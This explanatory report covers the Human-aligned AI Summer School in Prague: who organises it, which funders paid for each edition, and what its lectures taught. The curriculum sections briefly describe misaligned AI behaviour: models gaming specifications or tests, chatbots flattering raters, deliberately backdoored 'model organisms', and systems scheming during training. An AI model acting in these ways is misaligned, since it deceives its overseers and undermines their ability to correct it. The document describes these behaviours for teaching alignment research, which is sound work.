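# Open Philanthropy and the funding of the Human-aligned AI Summer School in Prague

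## What is the Human-aligned AI Summer School, and who runs it?

The Human-aligned AI Summer School is a four-day course on AI alignment that began in Prague in 2018. Epistea, a Prague nonprofit, organises it. All three known grants for the school came from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that pools many donors' money. Open Philanthropy, a much larger American grantmaker, made one known grant to Epistea, but it was for a different event, the 2025 ODYSSEY conference on theoretical alignment research.

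AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend and value. Engineers train modern AI systems rather than writing their behaviour line by line. They show a system examples or score its output, and the score is only a stand-in for what they want. A system can learn to raise its score in ways its makers would never accept. For instance, a chatbot that learns from users' ratings may learn to agree with whoever is rating it. Technical alignment researchers look for training methods, tests and mathematical theory that would close the gap between what the score rewards and what people want.

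The Human-aligned AI Summer School in Prague largely follows the usual format of an academic summer school, a short course outside term time at which working researchers lecture to graduate students and younger colleagues. Its organisers offer lectures, smaller workshops, expert panels and time for people to meet and sketch out projects, and they emphasise approaches and frameworks more than the newest results. *Human-Aligned AI Summer School*, an attendee's account of the first school, puts the talks at about 15 hours, a little under four hours a day. In a comment on that account, someone who was evidently one of the organisers warned readers not to confuse the school with AI Safety Camp, a programme with many of the same organisers and participants that was due to meet in Prague that October. The camp would give people a lot of time for their own research but no talks by senior researchers,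 while the school offered those talks, coffee breaks and social events, with hardly any time for research.

### Whom the school admits

The organisers have named much the same audience every year: researchers who want to learn about alignment, PhD students, people who work on machine learning outside universities, and talented students. They assume that participants already understand current machine learning and some of its theory, so the school introduces alignment without teaching the basics of AI.

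The fullest account of the entry requirements is *Human-aligned AI Summer School*, a listing by the privacy organisation Privacy Salon that appears to be for the 2022 school. Applicants needed to know deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) and reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). The organisers also recommended a basic grasp of the alignment problem, specification gaming (where a system meets the letter of its goal but not its intent), instrumental goals (aims, such as gaining resources, that would help with almost any final aim) and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a trained network). That year they also invited researchers from more distant fields, such as evolutionary biology, behavioural economics and statistical mechanics, hoping they would apply their own fields' knowledge to alignment.

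It is hard to tell how selective the school is. In *Apply now to Human-Aligned AI Summer School 2025* (2025) the organisers wrote that they had accepted a very strong cohort but still had places in late June, less than a month before the start, and would welcome help filling them. They were keen to reach technical students and researchers who were new to alignment but strong in machine learning, mathematics or computer science, and they had some funding for participants who needed it. Applicants therefore seem to have needed technical ability, with knowledge of alignment desirable but not essential. For 2026 the organisers urged people to apply early and expected most places to be filled by mid-June.

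### The six editions

| School | Dates | Planned attendance | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2–5 August 2018 | unknown | One lecturer spoke to about 30 students |
| Second | Between the 2018 and 2022 schools; probably 2019 | unknown | Exact dates unknown |
| Third | 4–7 August 2022 | 150 | Venue: Center for Theoretical Study, Charles University |
| Fourth | 17–20 July 2024 | 130 | |
| Fifth | 22–25 July 2025 | 120 | Places still open in late June |
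| Sixth | 13–16 July 2026 | unknown | Announced; no confirmation that it took place |

The grant records give only planned numbers, and actual attendance is unknown for every edition. The closest figure to a count is from the first school, where Daniel Filan, then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, was one of the lecturers. CHAI (2018) reported that he spoke to about 30 interested students there, but the whole school may well have been larger than one lecturer's audience. The 2025 school was planned for 120 people, but it still had places left that June, so that many may not have come. Planned attendance fell by a fifth between 2022 and 2025.

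The date of the second school is missing from the sequence, but it must fall between August 2018 and August 2022. The most likely year is 2019, though this is a guess based on the pandemic, which stopped most gatherings of this kind in 2020 and made them difficult in 2021. If the guess is right, the organiser was almost certainly the Czech Association for Effective Altruism, which in 2020 counted the school among its own past projects.

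The third school has firm dates, which *prg.ai newsletter #25* published in the summer of 2022. The newsletter, from a Prague association that promotes the city's AI research, also asked for students and other volunteers to prepare the venues, help with logistics and deal with participants in English. The international event had a planned attendance of 150 and relied partly on unpaid local help. Privacy Salon gave the location as the Center for Theoretical Study, an institute at Charles University, in Břehová street in the centre of Prague. Its listing has no year, but it fits 2022 because it appears between events of 31 July and 5 August and has the same invitation to biologists, economists and physicists as the newsletter.

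Anna Gajdova, Tomáš Gavenčiak, Vojta Kovarik and Jan Kulveit announced the sixth school on 20 May 2026, less than eight weeks before it was due to open. The managers of Hostačov, a château in the Czech Highlands, planned part of their season around it. In *Programming from July through early September 2026* (2026), they expected guests to move between their open residency and the school in Prague, which they listed as running 13–17 July, a day longer than the organisers did. The announcement and the programme are both plans, so they show only that the school probably went ahead.

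### The organisers

The school began as a project of the Czech Association for Effective Altruism (CZEA). Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out, by evidence and argument, how to do the most good with their money and time. A handful of them founded the Czech association in 2016. Its first large project was a conference, EAGxPrague 2016, which drew 122 participants and raised the association's membership from three to 15. In 2017 it handled the logistics of two workshops for the Center for Applied Rationality, a Berkeley organisation that teaches reasoning techniques. Sixty people from many countries attended them.

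Its members had planned to hold an AI safety workshop on university premises that same summer. They had trouble finding an academic partner because most of the interested senior researchers were too busy with their own grants and groups. When the opportunity for the rationality workshops came up, the organiser worked on those instead.

They tried again the next year. In its strategy for 2018, the Czech Association for Effective Altruism proposed a summer school on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. It argued that the field was so young that it had few institutions, and beginners mostly had to learn the basics without textbooks or teachers. A school would get people with a general quantitative education, in mathematics, computer science or philosophy, into research sooner. By 2022 the organisers were asking applicants for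 much more than that background. The association argued for Prague because a conference or workshop cost much less there than in Berlin or London, the city had good flights to Britain, and people in much of Germany could drive there in four or five hours.

The association did not have much money. It estimated that 500,000 Czech crowns, a little over $20,000, would fully fund all its projects that year, and it warned that the school in particular would depend on financing and on how much time members could spare. A foreign donor had, however, given it a grant to hire a full-time coordinator. The school took place that August, and two years later the Czech Association for Effective Altruism's *CZEA Strategy and Ultimate Report* (2020) listed it first among past projects. By then the association described part of its work as incubation, meaning that it backed people with early projects until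 those projects could win their own grants. CZEA was still formally involved in the school in 2022, when it received that year's grant.

Epistea has since taken over the supporting role. Jan Kulveit and a few collaborators founded it in 2019 to do research and teaching on rationality and epistemics, roughly the study of how people come to know things and reason well. They ran one experimental workshop on group rationality that summer and planned a series for 2020, but the workshops stopped when the pandemic came, and most of the original staff left. In 2022 Irena Kotíková was looking for a fiscal sponsor, a registered organisation that could receive and administer money for projects that weren't legal entities. She and Kulveit decided to turn Epistea into one, with Kotíková in charge.

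Epistea's *Announcing a new organization* separates the projects that the relaunched nonprofit ran from those it supported. The projects it ran included Fixed Point, a shared house and workspace in Prague, and the Prague Fall Season, a period of residencies and events. The summer school was one of the projects it supported. Support could mean keeping the accounts and making payments, booking travel and rooms, helping with visas and applications, or organising the event itself, but Epistea did not specify which of these the school received. Kotíková had four full-time staff and four contractors for all of this work.

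Epistea had no institutional funding at the time and paid that staff from project grants and overhead fees, the share of a project's money that a host organisation keeps for its own costs. A grant for one event can therefore help keep people employed who also work on another. Any such benefit to the school would be very indirect, and there is no indication of its size, but it is one reason to distinguish a grant to Epistea from a grant for the school.

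The academic side of the school is the Alignment of Complex Systems group (ACS), which Kulveit leads and which Epistea also supported. According to a staff biography from PAIR, a summer programme on AI and rationality for 16- to 21-year-olds, Kulveit came to ACS from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Kulveit's research includes hierarchical agency, the study of agents that are themselves made up of agents, as a company is made up of people. The biography places the group at the Center for Theoretical Study, which is also listed as the school's 2022 venue. The school's 2025 speakers included Kulveit, listed as a member of ACS Research at Charles University, and Kovarik, from the Czech Technical University.

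So the university gives the group an academic home and, in at least one year, gave the school an address. It is unclear whether it does more. The commenter who compared the school with AI Safety Camp in 2018 listed the camp's lack of university backing as one difference. This implies that the school had such backing from the start, but the comment doesn't specify who provided it or what form it took.

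The organisations around the school have changed more than the people. The Czech Association for Effective Altruism's profile on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, lists Kulveit as the organiser. Kulveit later co-founded Epistea, led ACS and helped announce the 2026 school. Anyone tracing the school's funding therefore has to search under several names, since a grant could go to the association, to Epistea or to an individual without mentioning the school in its title.

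### The two funders

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, recommends and makes grants in fields that range from malaria to AI safety. Its main funder is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) describes a "capacity building" team that funds organisations that connect and support people who want to work on global catastrophic risks. In 2024 that team opened a call for programmes and events, under which a summer school could plausibly apply. Berger, the chief executive, also cautioned that the public grants database generally leaves out money from donors other than Good Ventures. Those donors accounted for about 15% of the funds that Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024, so a grant's absence from the database is good evidence, but not proof, that it was not made.

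The Long-Term Future Fund is far smaller. It belongs to EA Funds, a group of funds that pool donations from people in and around effective altruism, and its own managers choose its grants. In the spring of 2023 it was spending about $1 million a month. According to EA Funds' *April 2023* (2023), Open Philanthropy had provided about 45% of the fund's money in 2022, the year of the fund's first known grant for the school. The managers wanted to reduce that dependence, and as a step towards this Open Philanthropy agreed to add two dollars for every dollar from small donors over the following six months, up to $3.5 million in all. Some of Open Philanthropy's money may well have reached the school through the fund, but the fund's managers decided to spend it there.

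## Who paid for the school, and what did Open Philanthropy fund?

The Long-Term Future Fund made all four known grants for the school, which total $406,000. Three of them date from 2022 to 2025 and total $385,000. The fund made the other in its November 2018 round, when it gave the Czech Association for Effective Altruism $21,000 for an "AI summer school", with Jan Kulveit named as the person behind it. The last row of the table shows Open Philanthropy's grant to Epistea for comparison.

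| Funder | Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund | Czech Association for Effective Altruism | November 2018 | $21,000 | "AI summer school" |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Czech Association for Effective Altruism | July 2022 | $110,000 | Third school |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Epistea | January 2024 | $160,000 | Fourth school, described as "Prague/Vienna" |
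| Long-Term Future Fund | Epistea | April 2025 | $115,000 | Fifth school |
| Open Philanthropy | Epistea | March 2025 | $326,630 | "AI Safety Conference" (ODYSSEY) |

### The money for each school

It is unclear who paid for the first school, in August 2018. The November grant came three months after that school ended, so it was most likely for the second. This makes 2019 a more likely date for the second school.

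The July 2022 grant is dated only a few weeks before the third school opened. The organisers must have made most of their commitments by then, so they probably had an earlier promise of the money, or else the date is when it was paid. The grant was large by the fund's standards. EA Funds reported that the fund paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, an average of about $37,000. The school received three times that average. Approval was not especially rare, though, since the managers accepted half of the applications they didn't reject at first sight.

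The 2024 grant is the largest of the four. Its mention of Vienna is odd, because *Announcing Human-aligned AI Summer School* gives Prague as the location. The International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main meetings, opened in Vienna on 21 July, the day after the school ended. The organisers may have considered holding some or all of the school there, or may have wanted to attract researchers travelling to the conference.

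The school may have had other funding in 2025. In late June, two months after the fund's grant, the organisers added a line to *Apply now to Human-Aligned AI Summer School 2025* saying they had "some additional funding for financial support". This could have been a new donation or part of the existing budget. The line suggests that participants normally paid something towards their attendance, even if only their own travel. For all six editions, it is unknown whether the school charged a fee and how much of its budget a fee would cover.

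No funder is known for the 2026 school. In April 2026, EA Funds' *Grants Database* listed 1,591 grants made between 2017 and 2025 and none from 2026. The fund made its grants for the two previous schools six months and three months before they opened, so a grant for the July 2026 school could easily have been made too late to appear in that list.

### What Open Philanthropy's grant bought

Open Philanthropy's March 2025 grant to Epistea, titled "AI Safety Conference", was for ODYSSEY, which took place in another country a month after the fifth school. The grant is easy to mistake for school funding because its title would fit the school and it is dated four months before the school.

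ODYSSEY was the second conference in a series called ILIAD, which began in the summer of 2024. It brought together more than 100 researchers in Berkeley from 25 to 29 August 2025, according to a copy of the conference website in Longterm Wiki's *ILIAD Conference on AI Safety and Governance*. Its subject was the mathematical theory of alignment. Topics included singular learning theory, which uses geometry to study how a network's internal settings affect what it learns, and agent foundations, which tries to define precisely what it means to have goals and act on them. The organisers ran it as an "unconference", at which participants propose and lead sessions, and also published proceedings. It would have been a poor substitute for the school for a newcomer.

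*Announcing ILIAD2* says that tickets would be free and that the organisers would help with travel and accommodation for those who needed it. Without ticket income, a conference needs a grant to cover nearly all its costs.

In July 2025 Open Philanthropy listed the grant at $200,000, under capacity building for global catastrophic risks. Later that year it updated the entry to two grants totalling $326,630, the figure that Good Ventures gives in *Showing grants tagged "Global Catastrophic Risks"*. If the first grant stayed the same, the second was for $126,630. The second looks like a top-up for the same conference, since both grants share one title and one entry. The only evidence that it went to the school is that the organisers reported additional funding at about the same time, but the Long-Term Future Fund had by then given the school its grant for the year.

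### Fiscal sponsorship

Epistea appears in both funders' records because it works as a fiscal sponsor for other people's projects.

Suppose some researchers want to hold a conference that will cost about $100,000. The project has no bank account, and many funders prefer to pay a registered body or can only pay one. So the researchers agree terms with a sponsor, usually for a percentage of whatever they raise, and apply for a grant that names the sponsor as the organisation to pay. If the funder likes the plan for the conference, it signs an agreement with the sponsor that states what the money is for. With a fee of 8%, the sponsor would keep $8,000 of a $100,000 grant and hold $92,000 for the conference. The researchers choose the speakers and the venue, while the sponsor signs the contracts, pays the bills and accounts to the funder for the spending. If any money is left, the sponsor normally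 has to ask the funder before spending it on something else.

The funder will probably enter the sponsor's name in its database, because it paid the sponsor. A search for "Epistea" therefore finds grants for projects that may have only their sponsor in common.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund is a useful example because it lists each project separately from the charity that receives the money. It organises grant rounds, mainly for Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped to create Skype. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists Epistea as the receiving charity for three projects. They are Amplifying AI Safety, with $30,000, Live Theory, with $128,000, and Kulveit's research group, ACS, with $706,000, of which $306,000 depended on the group finding other donors to match it. The $30,000 is for "general support of Amplifying AI Safety", not for Epistea. The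 organisers also warned that they might change details as applicants sent them news of their fiscal sponsors, so they evidently regarded the choice of sponsor as an administrative detail.

A project can also keep its funders after leaving its sponsor. PIBBSS, a programme that brings researchers from fields such as biology and the social sciences into work on AI, received $186,000 from Tallinn in the second round of 2023. Longterm Wiki's *General Support of PIBBSS* lists Epistea as the receiving charity. By the 2025 round, Tallinn's recommended support had risen to $1,014,000, and PIBBSS had its own organisation, Principles of Intelligence, to receive the money instead of Epistea. The Iliad conferences may also be moving to their own organisation, since The Iliad Project describes itself, on what seems to be a draft website, as a nonprofit that organises them.

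So the ODYSSEY grant could have helped the school only through Epistea's fee. The percentage Epistea charged is unknown. At 10%, which is only a guess, Epistea would have kept about $33,000, and it had to cover its work on ODYSSEY from that money before spending any on anything else.

It is harder to tell whether the grant to ACS, the school's academic partner, helped pay for the school, although that grant came from Tallinn and not from Open Philanthropy. It was for general support, so ACS could decide how its staff spent their time, and some of that time may well have gone into the school. The school itself is not among the projects in the 2025 announcement.

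### Open Philanthropy's money in the Long-Term Future Fund

A better argument that Open Philanthropy supported the school involves EA Funds instead of Epistea. Open Philanthropy gave EA Funds large sums, EA Funds passed much of the money to the Long-Term Future Fund, and that fund paid for the school.

Open Philanthropy made the largest of these awards five months before the fund's 2022 grant for the school, and Good Ventures lists it as *Effective Altruism Funds — Regranting Support*. Good Ventures also lists an award from February 2023, including $150,000 for operating costs. Two more awards have separate entries, *Effective Altruism Funds — Regranting and Operations Support (May 2023)* and *Effective Altruism Funds — Regranting and Operations Support (December 2023)*.

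| Date | Open Philanthropy to EA Funds | For |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | $7,783,000 over two years | Regranting by both funds |
| February 2023 | $3,150,000 | Regranting by both funds; operations |
| May 2023 | $3,370,000 | Regranting by both funds; operations |
| December 2023 | $5,026,513 | Regranting by both funds; operations |

These come to $19.3 million, but the Long-Term Future Fund did not get all of it. "Both funds" means that fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports the effective altruism movement. Open Philanthropy did not publish how the money was to be divided between them.

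The December 2023 award probably includes that year's donation matching. By 21 December the Long-Term Future Fund had used up the full $3.5 million on offer, which required at least $1.75 million from other donors at the matching rate of two dollars for one. The Infrastructure Fund, which had the same offer, had received about $1.3 million in matching. Matching for the two funds totaled $4.8 million, close to the $5.03 million that Open Philanthropy awarded that month, and operating costs could account for the difference.

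A simple way to trace the money is to assume that each grant draws proportionally on all of the fund's income over some period. Open Philanthropy's notional part in a grant is then the size of the grant multiplied by Open Philanthropy's share of that income. In 2022 its share was about 45%, so its notional part in that year's $110,000 grant for the school was about $49,500.

The notional part is harder to estimate for the later grants. The matching ran in the months before the January 2024 grant, and Open Philanthropy supplied two-thirds of the matched money. If the fund had paid for the school entirely from matched money, f would be two-thirds and the notional part about $107,000. At the 2022 share, the notional part would be $72,000. There is no figure to work with for November 2018 or April 2025.

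The calculations are correct, but they describe an accounting convention. The fund did not earmark Open Philanthropy's money for 45 cents of each dollar it gave the school. The same formula also assigns a share to every other donor. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues (2021) noted in *July 2021* that Tallinn gave the fund $675,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2021. If a share of the pool made Open Philanthropy a funder of the school, anyone who gave the fund $50 that year would be one too.

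The formula also doesn't measure what difference Open Philanthropy made. The fund's managers score applications and pay for those above a certain bar. With less money in 2022, they would have raised the bar and dropped the lowest-scoring projects. The school would still have received its full $110,000 if its score was high, but nothing if its score was just above the original bar. Open Philanthropy's support therefore probably added either $0 or $110,000 to the school's funding, and $49,500 is roughly a midpoint between the two. The school's score isn't public, but when the managers did raise the bar at the end of 2022, they calculated that 28% of their earlier grants that year would have fallen below it.

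#### Whether the fund chose independently

The pool argument would be stronger if Open Philanthropy had influenced which projects the fund chose, and in 2022 the two organisations were close. Asya Bergal became chair of the fund in February 2021 and joined Open Philanthropy's staff that April. A 2023 EA Funds update said that she planned to step down as chair that October, so an Open Philanthropy employee chaired the fund when it made its 2022 grant for the school. The update also described several conversations with managers who thought they should give Open Philanthropy's views more weight in their decisions than either the update's writer or Open Philanthropy's own grantmaker thought necessary. Over the previous year, Open Philanthropy had covered EA Funds' entire operating budget.

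That is more influence than a donor usually has, but it falls well short of a decision about the school. Open Philanthropy's grants came with very few restrictions, and the organisation could see little of what the funds did, although Bergal and another employee could see a good deal. Most of the Long-Term Future Fund's money over its lifetime had come from other sources. In 2021, Bergal also told readers of the fund's grant reports that a grant from the fund did not indicate that Open Philanthropy was more likely to support the same project, nor a rejection that it was less likely to.

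If Bergal left on schedule, the ties were looser by January 2024. Claire Zabel, who oversaw this area of Open Philanthropy's grantmaking, explained in the same update that the matching was meant to add weight to the judgement of outside donors, and that readers shouldn't necessarily take it as a strong endorsement of the funds. She added, however, that the funds had often found projects that seemed valuable and that Open Philanthropy had not come across itself. So Open Philanthropy knew roughly what kinds of projects it was paying for, and a summer school on alignment fits among them, but it decided to support a group of people who would choose the projects. When the Long-Term Future Fund later advertised for a new chair, it presented itself as a way for the field to depend less on Open Philanthropy's outlook.

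### Grants that the databases could miss

Open Philanthropy has made no known direct grant to the school or to the Czech Association for Effective Altruism. If Open Philanthropy doesn't publish all its grants, it could have made one that isn't public.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, says in *Our Process for Publishing Grants* that its databases include the "vast majority" of its grants, usually within a few months. An earlier version, Open Philanthropy's *Our Process for Publishing Grant Pages*, lists reasons for leaving a grant out. A hostile government might target the recipient, opponents might use the information to prepare a response, or the recipient might ask for privacy. The first two reasons hardly apply to a summer school in Prague that advertises for students. The third is possible but unlikely, since the same organisers accepted publicly disclosed grants from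 the Long-Term Future Fund.

Open Philanthropy's rule about individuals leaves a wider gap. Since 2023 it has in most cases left people's names off the pages for grants to individuals, and it has removed names from some older pages. The Long-Term Future Fund's 2018 grant had Kulveit's name on it. If Open Philanthropy had made a similar grant to one of the organisers personally, a search for that person, Epistea or the school might well turn up nothing. Open Philanthropy also generally leaves out contracts unless they serve much the same purpose as a grant, and it combines some similar grants in a single entry, which could include travel support for a few participants without identifying it.

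EA Funds' records have gaps too. EA Funds said when it launched its grants database that it covers only public grants. Between January 2022 and April 2023 alone, 52 Long-Term Future Fund grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, asked to be left out of the public reports. The database also explains less than the earlier reports, in which fund managers gave their reasons for making grants. A database entry lists the fund, the recipient, the amount and a summary of the project, which shows that the fund paid for the school but not what its managers hoped the grant would achieve.

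## What does the school teach, and who teaches it?

The lecturers at the first school, in 2018, spoke mostly about how an idealised AI agent could infer a person's goals, choose well with limited computing power, or avoid doing damage while pursuing its own goal. By 2024, the organisers devoted much of the programme to language models and how engineers train and test them. Most of the lecturers the organisers have named work at universities or AI companies, and some of the organisers also teach.

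### The format

The organisers have hardly changed the school's mix of lectures, workshops and panels. Some lectures form a series on one topic. Privacy Salon's *Human-Aligned AI Summer School* describes the 2022 programme, and *Announcing Human-aligned AI Summer School* repeats that description almost word for word two years later.

The school's preference for frameworks over new results makes sense for a short course in a fast-moving field. For example, a lecture on new results might report that one training method made a chatbot flatter its users less. A framework would explain why training on users' ratings produces flattery, and students could apply that explanation to later methods too.

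The organisers publish the detailed programme only shortly before each school. They keep an archive of recordings from previous years, which is probably the best place to find out who spoke at a particular school.

### 2018: learning what people want

The following account of the first school comes from one attendee, who wrote up the talks from memory a few days later and left some out.

Daniel Filan lectured on value learning, in which a machine infers people's values from their behaviour. The ambitious version aims to learn what people want in the long run, and the narrow version their immediate subgoals, such as putting the kettle on.

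The main technique was inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain a given behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning finds behaviour that earns a given reward. The same behaviour can have several explanations. For example, a driver who takes the longer road home every day may like the view, dislike tolls or not know the shorter road.

Filan described two methods. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning starts with a probability for each possible reward and raises it for the rewards that make the observed behaviour likely:

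P(reward | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | reward) × P(reward)

To calculate the middle term, the program must work out how a competent planner would act under each candidate reward, which takes far too long with thousands of candidates. The maximum entropy method instead assumes that a route's probability grows exponentially with its reward, and treats the reward as a weighted sum of features such as time and tolls. The program then adjusts the weights until its predicted routes match the real ones on average, which is easier to approximate.

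Both methods need a model of how rational people are, which was one of Filan's reasons for doubting value learning altogether. If a driver takes a long road because they don't know a shorter one, a program that assumes they know every road will infer that they prefer the long one. The true reward may also not be among the candidates, and it is often unclear what counts as an action. In a football match, an action could be a step, a pass or a whole attack.

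People also behave differently when they know a machine is learning from them, and may slow down to demonstrate something. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning treats this as a game between the person and the machine. Both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is, so the person gains by teaching.

The off-switch game uses the same idea. Say a robot has a plan that is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10 to its owner. If it acts at once, the expected value is 0. If it first gives the owner a chance to switch it off, and the owner stops only bad plans, the expected value is half of 10, or 5. The robot therefore does better by leaving the switch alone, although this advantage shrinks if the owner makes mistakes.

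Filan's last technique, inverse reward design, has the machine treat the reward its designers wrote as evidence of what they wanted rather than a definitive statement of it. A cautious delivery robot using this technique would avoid ice if its designers had considered only dry roads.

### 2018: limited and embedded agents

Daniel Braun lectured on bounded rationality, the study of how agents choose when information and computing power are scarce. Braun measured the effort of a decision by the information it takes to narrow down the options. Going from eight equally likely options to four costs one bit, and going from eight to one costs three. In the standard version of this theory, an agent with default habits p₀ picks the probabilities p that maximise

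expected utility − c × (information needed to move from p₀ to p)

where c is the price of information. The solution is to choose each option x with probability proportional to p₀(x) × exp(U(x)/c), where U is utility and the information is in natural units. If two routes are equally likely by default and one is better by 1 unit, an agent with c = 1 takes the better route 73% of the time. With c = 0.2 it does so 99% of the time.

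Researchers call an agent that follows this exponential rule "Boltzmann-rational". In a second talk, on planning, Filan argued that people depart from the rule because they plan in layers, for example deciding to fly before deciding how to reach the airport. Hierarchical reinforcement learning can represent such plans by treating a sequence of steps as one choice, called an option. The usual equations for the value of a situation still hold.

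Abram Demski gave two talks on agent foundations. The first was about the Jeffrey-Bolker axioms, rules for rational preference that allow the same preferences to fit different beliefs. For example, one agent might give dry weather and rain a 50% chance each and value them at 1 and −1. Another might give dry weather a 75% chance and a value of ⅔, and rain a 25% chance and a value of −2. Both expect 0 overall and rank the possibilities in the same order. Similar conversions work for longer lists of outcomes, so an observer who knew only the preferences couldn't separate the agent's beliefs from its desires. Leonard Savage's better-known axioms, by contrast, give an agent a single set of probabilities.

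The attendee took this as a challenge to agents that learn by Bayesian updating, but was among several people who left confused and asked Demski what the talk meant. Demski's second talk covered the problems of an embedded agent, which is part of the world it has to reason about.

### 2018: the vase on the conveyor belt

Victoria Krakovna lectured on side effects, the damage a machine does while pursuing its goal. One remedy is to penalize the machine for changing its environment. Krakovna wanted a penalty that covers only unnecessary changes, separates what the machine caused from what would have happened anyway, and weighs irreversible changes more heavily.

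An obvious way to handle the second requirement is to compare the world with an "inaction baseline", meaning what would have happened if the machine had done nothing. But this can go wrong. Suppose a vase is moving along a conveyor belt and will fall off the end and break. A robot earns 10 points for lifting it off, and loses 8 if the world ends up different from the baseline, in which the vase is broken. (The numbers are only for illustration.)

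| What the robot does | Vase at the end | Reward | Baseline penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Broken | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Saves the vase | Intact | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Saves the vase, then breaks it | Broken | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The robot does best by collecting its reward and then smashing the vase.

Krakovna's answer was relative reachability, which penalises the robot only for making states of the world harder to reach than they would have been by default. A saved vase can still be broken later, so saving it incurs no penalty and the robot keeps all 10 points. It would also get 10 for saving the vase and then breaking it, so the rule removes the reason to break the vase without adding a reason to keep it. Even a small penalty for extra effort would lead the robot to leave the vase intact. If the vase had been standing safely on the floor, the robot would be penalised for knocking it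 over, because a broken vase can't be made intact again.

The method led to safe behaviour in simple grid worlds, including a conveyor belt and a box-pushing puzzle. It was unclear how to calculate the baseline in a more realistic setting, or whether the method would work for AGI. A machine that cured cancer would also lengthen people's lives, and someone would have to decide whether that was part of the task.

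### 2022 and 2024: language models arrive

In 2022 the organisers kept to a general description. *prg.ai newsletter #25* promised the latest trends in alignment research and "more advanced frameworks".

Their plans for 2024 were more specific and listed six topics. The first was an overview of the alignment problem, and the second was the alignment of large language models by "RLHF, DPO and beyond", including the shortcomings of these methods.

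Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three steps. First, people compare pairs of answers from a model. Engineers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. Finally, they train the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty if its answers differ too much from its original ones.

The last step has the same mathematical form as Braun's bounded agent. The starting model supplies the default habits p₀, and the penalty corresponds to Braun's penalty for processing information. The best model therefore gives each answer a probability proportional to p₀ × exp(reward/c). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) inverts this formula to express the reward in terms of the ideal probabilities, up to a constant that cancels when two answers to the same question are compared. Engineers can then train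 the language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model.

So RLHF is more closely related to the 2018 lectures than it seems. It is a kind of value learning that uses comparisons instead of demonstrations, and Filan's worry about human rationality applies to it. If raters mistake a confident answer for a correct one, the model will learn to sound confident.

Two more of the 2024 topics, interpretability and evaluation (testing what a system does), concerned existing systems. The fifth was alignment theory. The organisers contrasted it with "prosaic" work on current systems because its goal is a deeper understanding that generalises better.

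The last was alignment among many agents and people. The organisers asked what an AI should be aligned to when several parties have a stake in it. A shop's AI assistant, for example, may have to serve both the shop and the customer while bargaining with another company's AI. The organisers argued that any solution to the alignment problem has to work in such settings.

### 2025: three areas and ten speakers

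The organisers divided the fifth school into three areas. One was technical research, which included evaluations and mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to trace the computations inside a network. It also covered scalable oversight, the supervision of AI whose work people can't easily check, for instance by using a second AI to look for errors. The remaining topic was model organisms of misalignment, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a fault. A researcher might train a model to write flawed code whenever a certain word appears, then test whether ordinary safety training removes the behaviour.

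The second area, strategy, covered how soon powerful AI might arrive, how to govern it, economic models of its development, and gradual disempowerment, which is the risk that people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy and government. The third area, foundational frameworks, returned to bounded rationality and theories of agency and also covered cooperation among many agents.

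| Speaker | Affiliation in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger (remote) | Anthropic |
| Noah Siegel | Google DeepMind |
| Standa Fort | An unnamed start-up; formerly Anthropic and DeepMind |
| Jan Kulveit | Charles University (ACS Research) |
| Vojta Kovarik | Czech Technical University |
| Fazl Barez | University of Oxford |
| Lewis Hammond | University of Oxford and Cooperative AI Foundation |
| Gavin Leech | University of Cambridge and Arb Research |
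| Torben Swoboda | KU Leuven and Vlerick Business School |
| Nathaniel Sauerberg | University of Texas at Austin |

Seven of the ten had a university affiliation. Hubinger and Siegel worked at companies that build the most advanced models, and Fort had worked at both companies. Students could hear from people with direct experience of how such companies work. None of the four lecturers in the attendee's account of 2018 was on the list.

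### 2026: old arguments and new training methods

The organisers were still confirming speakers when they announced the sixth school in May 2026, but they had chosen five topics.

They planned to start with the classical arguments for AI risk and ask how well a decade of evidence supported each one. One argument is that AI abilities may jump too suddenly for people to correct mistakes. Another concerns mesa-optimisation, in which training produces a system that pursues a goal of its own, which may differ from the one its designers intended. A third concerns scheming, in which a system behaves well during training so that it can pursue other aims later. In 2018 researchers had to discuss much of this in the abstract, but by 2026 they could look for signs of it in working systems.

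The second topic was post-training, which turns a model that has learned to predict text into a useful assistant. The organisers listed character training, which shapes the model's personality and values, and mid-training, an extra stage on selected material between the main training and the final adjustments. They also listed reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check, such as running a program's tests, replaces the human rater. This avoids the rater's errors but not specification gaming, since a model may find a way to pass the tests without solving the problem.

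The organisers' "Understanding AIs" category covers methods ranging from mechanistic interpretability to the psychology of language models, which studies a model through its behaviour.

The fourth topic is representational alignment, which concerns whether capable systems come to represent the world in similar ways. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, different learners tend to settle on the same concepts because the structure of the world makes those concepts useful. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is that the internal representations of different networks converge as the networks improve. If this convergence extends to human concepts, an AI may already have something close to our idea of harm, and engineers would only need to point to it. If it doesn't, a system could agree with people on every familiar case but disagree on a new one.

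The last topic was how to align complex systems made up of people, AIs and institutions, including a whole civilisation after AGI.

### The organisers' own research

Chatbots changed the whole field between 2018 and 2024, and that is enough to explain the school's move towards language models. A course that ignored chatbots would have been of little use to someone who wanted to work in the field.

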